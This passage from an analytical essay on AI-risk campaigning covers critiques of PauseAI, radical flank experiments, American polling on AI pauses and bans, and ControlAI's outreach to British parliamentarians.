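PauseAI attracts much of this criticism, some of it from people who share its concern. They think its protests are juvenile and make everyone who works on AI safety look less serious. One compared policy work to a professional football match in which an untrained player runs onto the pitch and his teammates have to make up for his mistakes. Another objected that PauseAI copies the climate movement without having the same scientific consensus behind it, and that blockading an AI company's office only makes protesters look like caricatures of doomsayers. Blockades are more StopAI's method than PauseAI's. The same critic feared that an alliance with artists, environmentalists and other opponents of AI would end up fighting image generators, which have little to do with extinction.

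PauseAI's defenders replied that shouting that a company head is "reckless" is tame by the standards of protest. They said the professionals were not even asking for what was needed, because chip registries and compulsory tests achieve nothing unless development stops when a model crosses a red line. They also thought the stakes justified trying even if success was unlikely.

The complaint about scientific consensus is somewhat weaker now than it was then. Soares wrote in September 2026 that it had become mainstream among AI researchers to believe that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The fear about alliances remains reasonable, because groups that oppose AI for different reasons will want different laws.

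### Experiments on radical groups

Campaigners sometimes argue that a radical group helps moderate ones by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect, and a negative one is when the radicals discredit everyone instead. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested for both effects.

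In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either better farm conditions or a complete end to eating animals, and used either peaceful marches or radical methods such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood. Everyone read the same description of the moderate group. Support for this group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about radical methods and 5.01 among the others. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, the corresponding averages were 73.15 and 69.31 out of 100. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

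Only the first group's methods affected support for the moderates. Its radical aims had no significant effect in either experiment. MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI have radical aims but mostly use books, lobbying and lawful protests. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that these groups' demands will make licensing look moderate or discredit it.

Radical aims did reduce support for the group that held them, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the first experiment, a larger fall than radical methods caused. However, the aims in these experiments would have taken meat or fossil fuels away from people who use them every day, whereas a halt to AI would mostly withhold products that don't exist yet. Demanding a halt might therefore reduce a group's support less.

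Other studies have mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical group raised support for moderates in an experiment with 485 people about a British university's catering. In a second experiment, with 455 people and about an American anti-fracking movement, the radical group's presence lowered support for the radicals instead. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six further experiments, by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. Researchers also surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022. They found that people who had become more aware of the group tended to identify more with the moderate Friends of the Earth.

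None of this research is about AI. It measures how the public feels about campaign groups, so it cannot show how a legislator would vote. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably strengthened the contrast. In real politics, opponents would try to convince people that the moderates and the radicals were the same.

### Polls on pauses and bans

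In American polls, large majorities support restricting AI, but the size of the majority for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. The clearest evidence is an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (margin of error 4.2 percentage points), whose full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

| What the institute asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
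| Choose between a ban and no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Choose between guardrails and no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |
| Choose between a ban and guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

The ban would make it illegal to build "AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" until research had proved that such systems would be safe. This pause is much broader than a ban on superintelligence. The "regulatory guardrails" would require companies to meet safety and security standards and stop their most advanced models from helping to make bioweapons or "evading human control".

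The institute concludes in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative". It found evidence for this when it asked about local data centres. Support for banning them fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with guardrails. If legislators behave in the same way, campaigners for a halt have some reason to fear that passing a milder law would make a ban less likely.

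But the guardrails, as the question described them, would solve the problem that campaigners say nobody can solve. Voters who chose them may have wanted AI that stays under control and believed the pollster that a rule could ensure it. That would explain why 82 per cent wanted proof of control first but only 21 per cent chose the ban. A fairer poll would tell people that experts disagree about whether such guardrails can work on a superintelligence.

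Other polls show the same broad pattern:

- In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, 64 per cent of American adults supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Even more, 73 per cent, supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so many people must have favoured both.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
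- The same month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported the majority for the bill that its title gives.
- In October, 64 per cent of Americans told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that AI was developing "too fast", while 27 per cent chose "about right", according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
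- Later that month, a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette found that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as reported by Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

Congress might not be able to pass a ban even if the public supports one, because politicians respond to the issues that decide votes, and AI has not usually been one of them. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two. The Hugging Face break-in and the September resignations came later and may have changed this.

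Opponents of regulation, by contrast, care enough to spend heavily. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that technology companies and investors were preparing up to $200 million for the 2026 midterm elections to unseat politicians they considered too unfriendly to AI. A member of Congress could therefore lose more by supporting a popular ban than by ignoring it.

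### Talking about extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed how an audience responded to a blunt warning. At a Harvard event, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered objections. Before and after, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by 12 points among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

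The audience had chosen to come and was already very worried, there was no control group, and the speaker helped write the study. Nobody asked the audience about any law. The results suggest that a frank talk can make newcomers more worried, at least for an evening, but the polls show that worried people don't necessarily make AI a priority.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal focus groups, using dials to record their reactions. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most persuasive case for guardrails started with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with catastrophe. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post from the same year, gives campaigners similar advice. Focus groups are too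 small to represent the public, and these groups judged a case for guardrails, not for a ban. The finding is about the order of the argument, so it is not a reason to leave extinction out.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has the most direct evidence about legislators. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, held more than 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, and parliamentarians themselves attended 126 of those. ControlAI asked them to support a public statement that mentions "the risk of extinction from AI" in its first sentence. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

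They were wrong, as 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, and that about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after meeting its staff. About three people did this work full time, starting with no contacts in Parliament. The article discloses a conflict of interest because its writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded.

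ControlAI's campaign is good evidence that speaking frankly about extinction does not put off every politician. It isn't evidence that frankness helped, because ControlAI did not ask a comparable group to sign a version of the statement without the word "extinction". The politicians who agreed to a meeting may also have been more open to the subject than those who refused.

ControlAI's campaign is weaker evidence for making large demands. ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence, but its statement asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the government had already promised. García Martínez says ControlAI argued for a prohibition more directly once parliamentarians understood the problem. Some of them were calling for one by December 2025, and more than 70 MPs and peers backed Alex Sobel's bill in September 2026. ControlAI described the danger as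 bluntly as Soares recommends but began with a cautious request. An expert who does the same can avoid misleading anyone by saying from the start that regulation is only a first step.

In March 2026 Sobel also proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven other MPs from three parties sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

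MPs' signatures are a poor guide to whether a law will pass. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that ControlAI recruited unusually fast. One of the eight, the People's Pledge, won the support of only 87 MPs for a referendum on leaving the European Union. Britain still held one, but most of the public and much of the press already supported the idea. Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a binding climate law in 2005 and got 412 MPs, or 64 per cent of the Commons, to sign a parliamentary motion. The Climate Change Act passed three and a half years after the campaign began. In May 2026, about 7 per cent of MPs supported ControlAI.

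Most of them were also backbenchers, while the AI industry concentrated on ministers, whose government rejected Sobel's bill. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.
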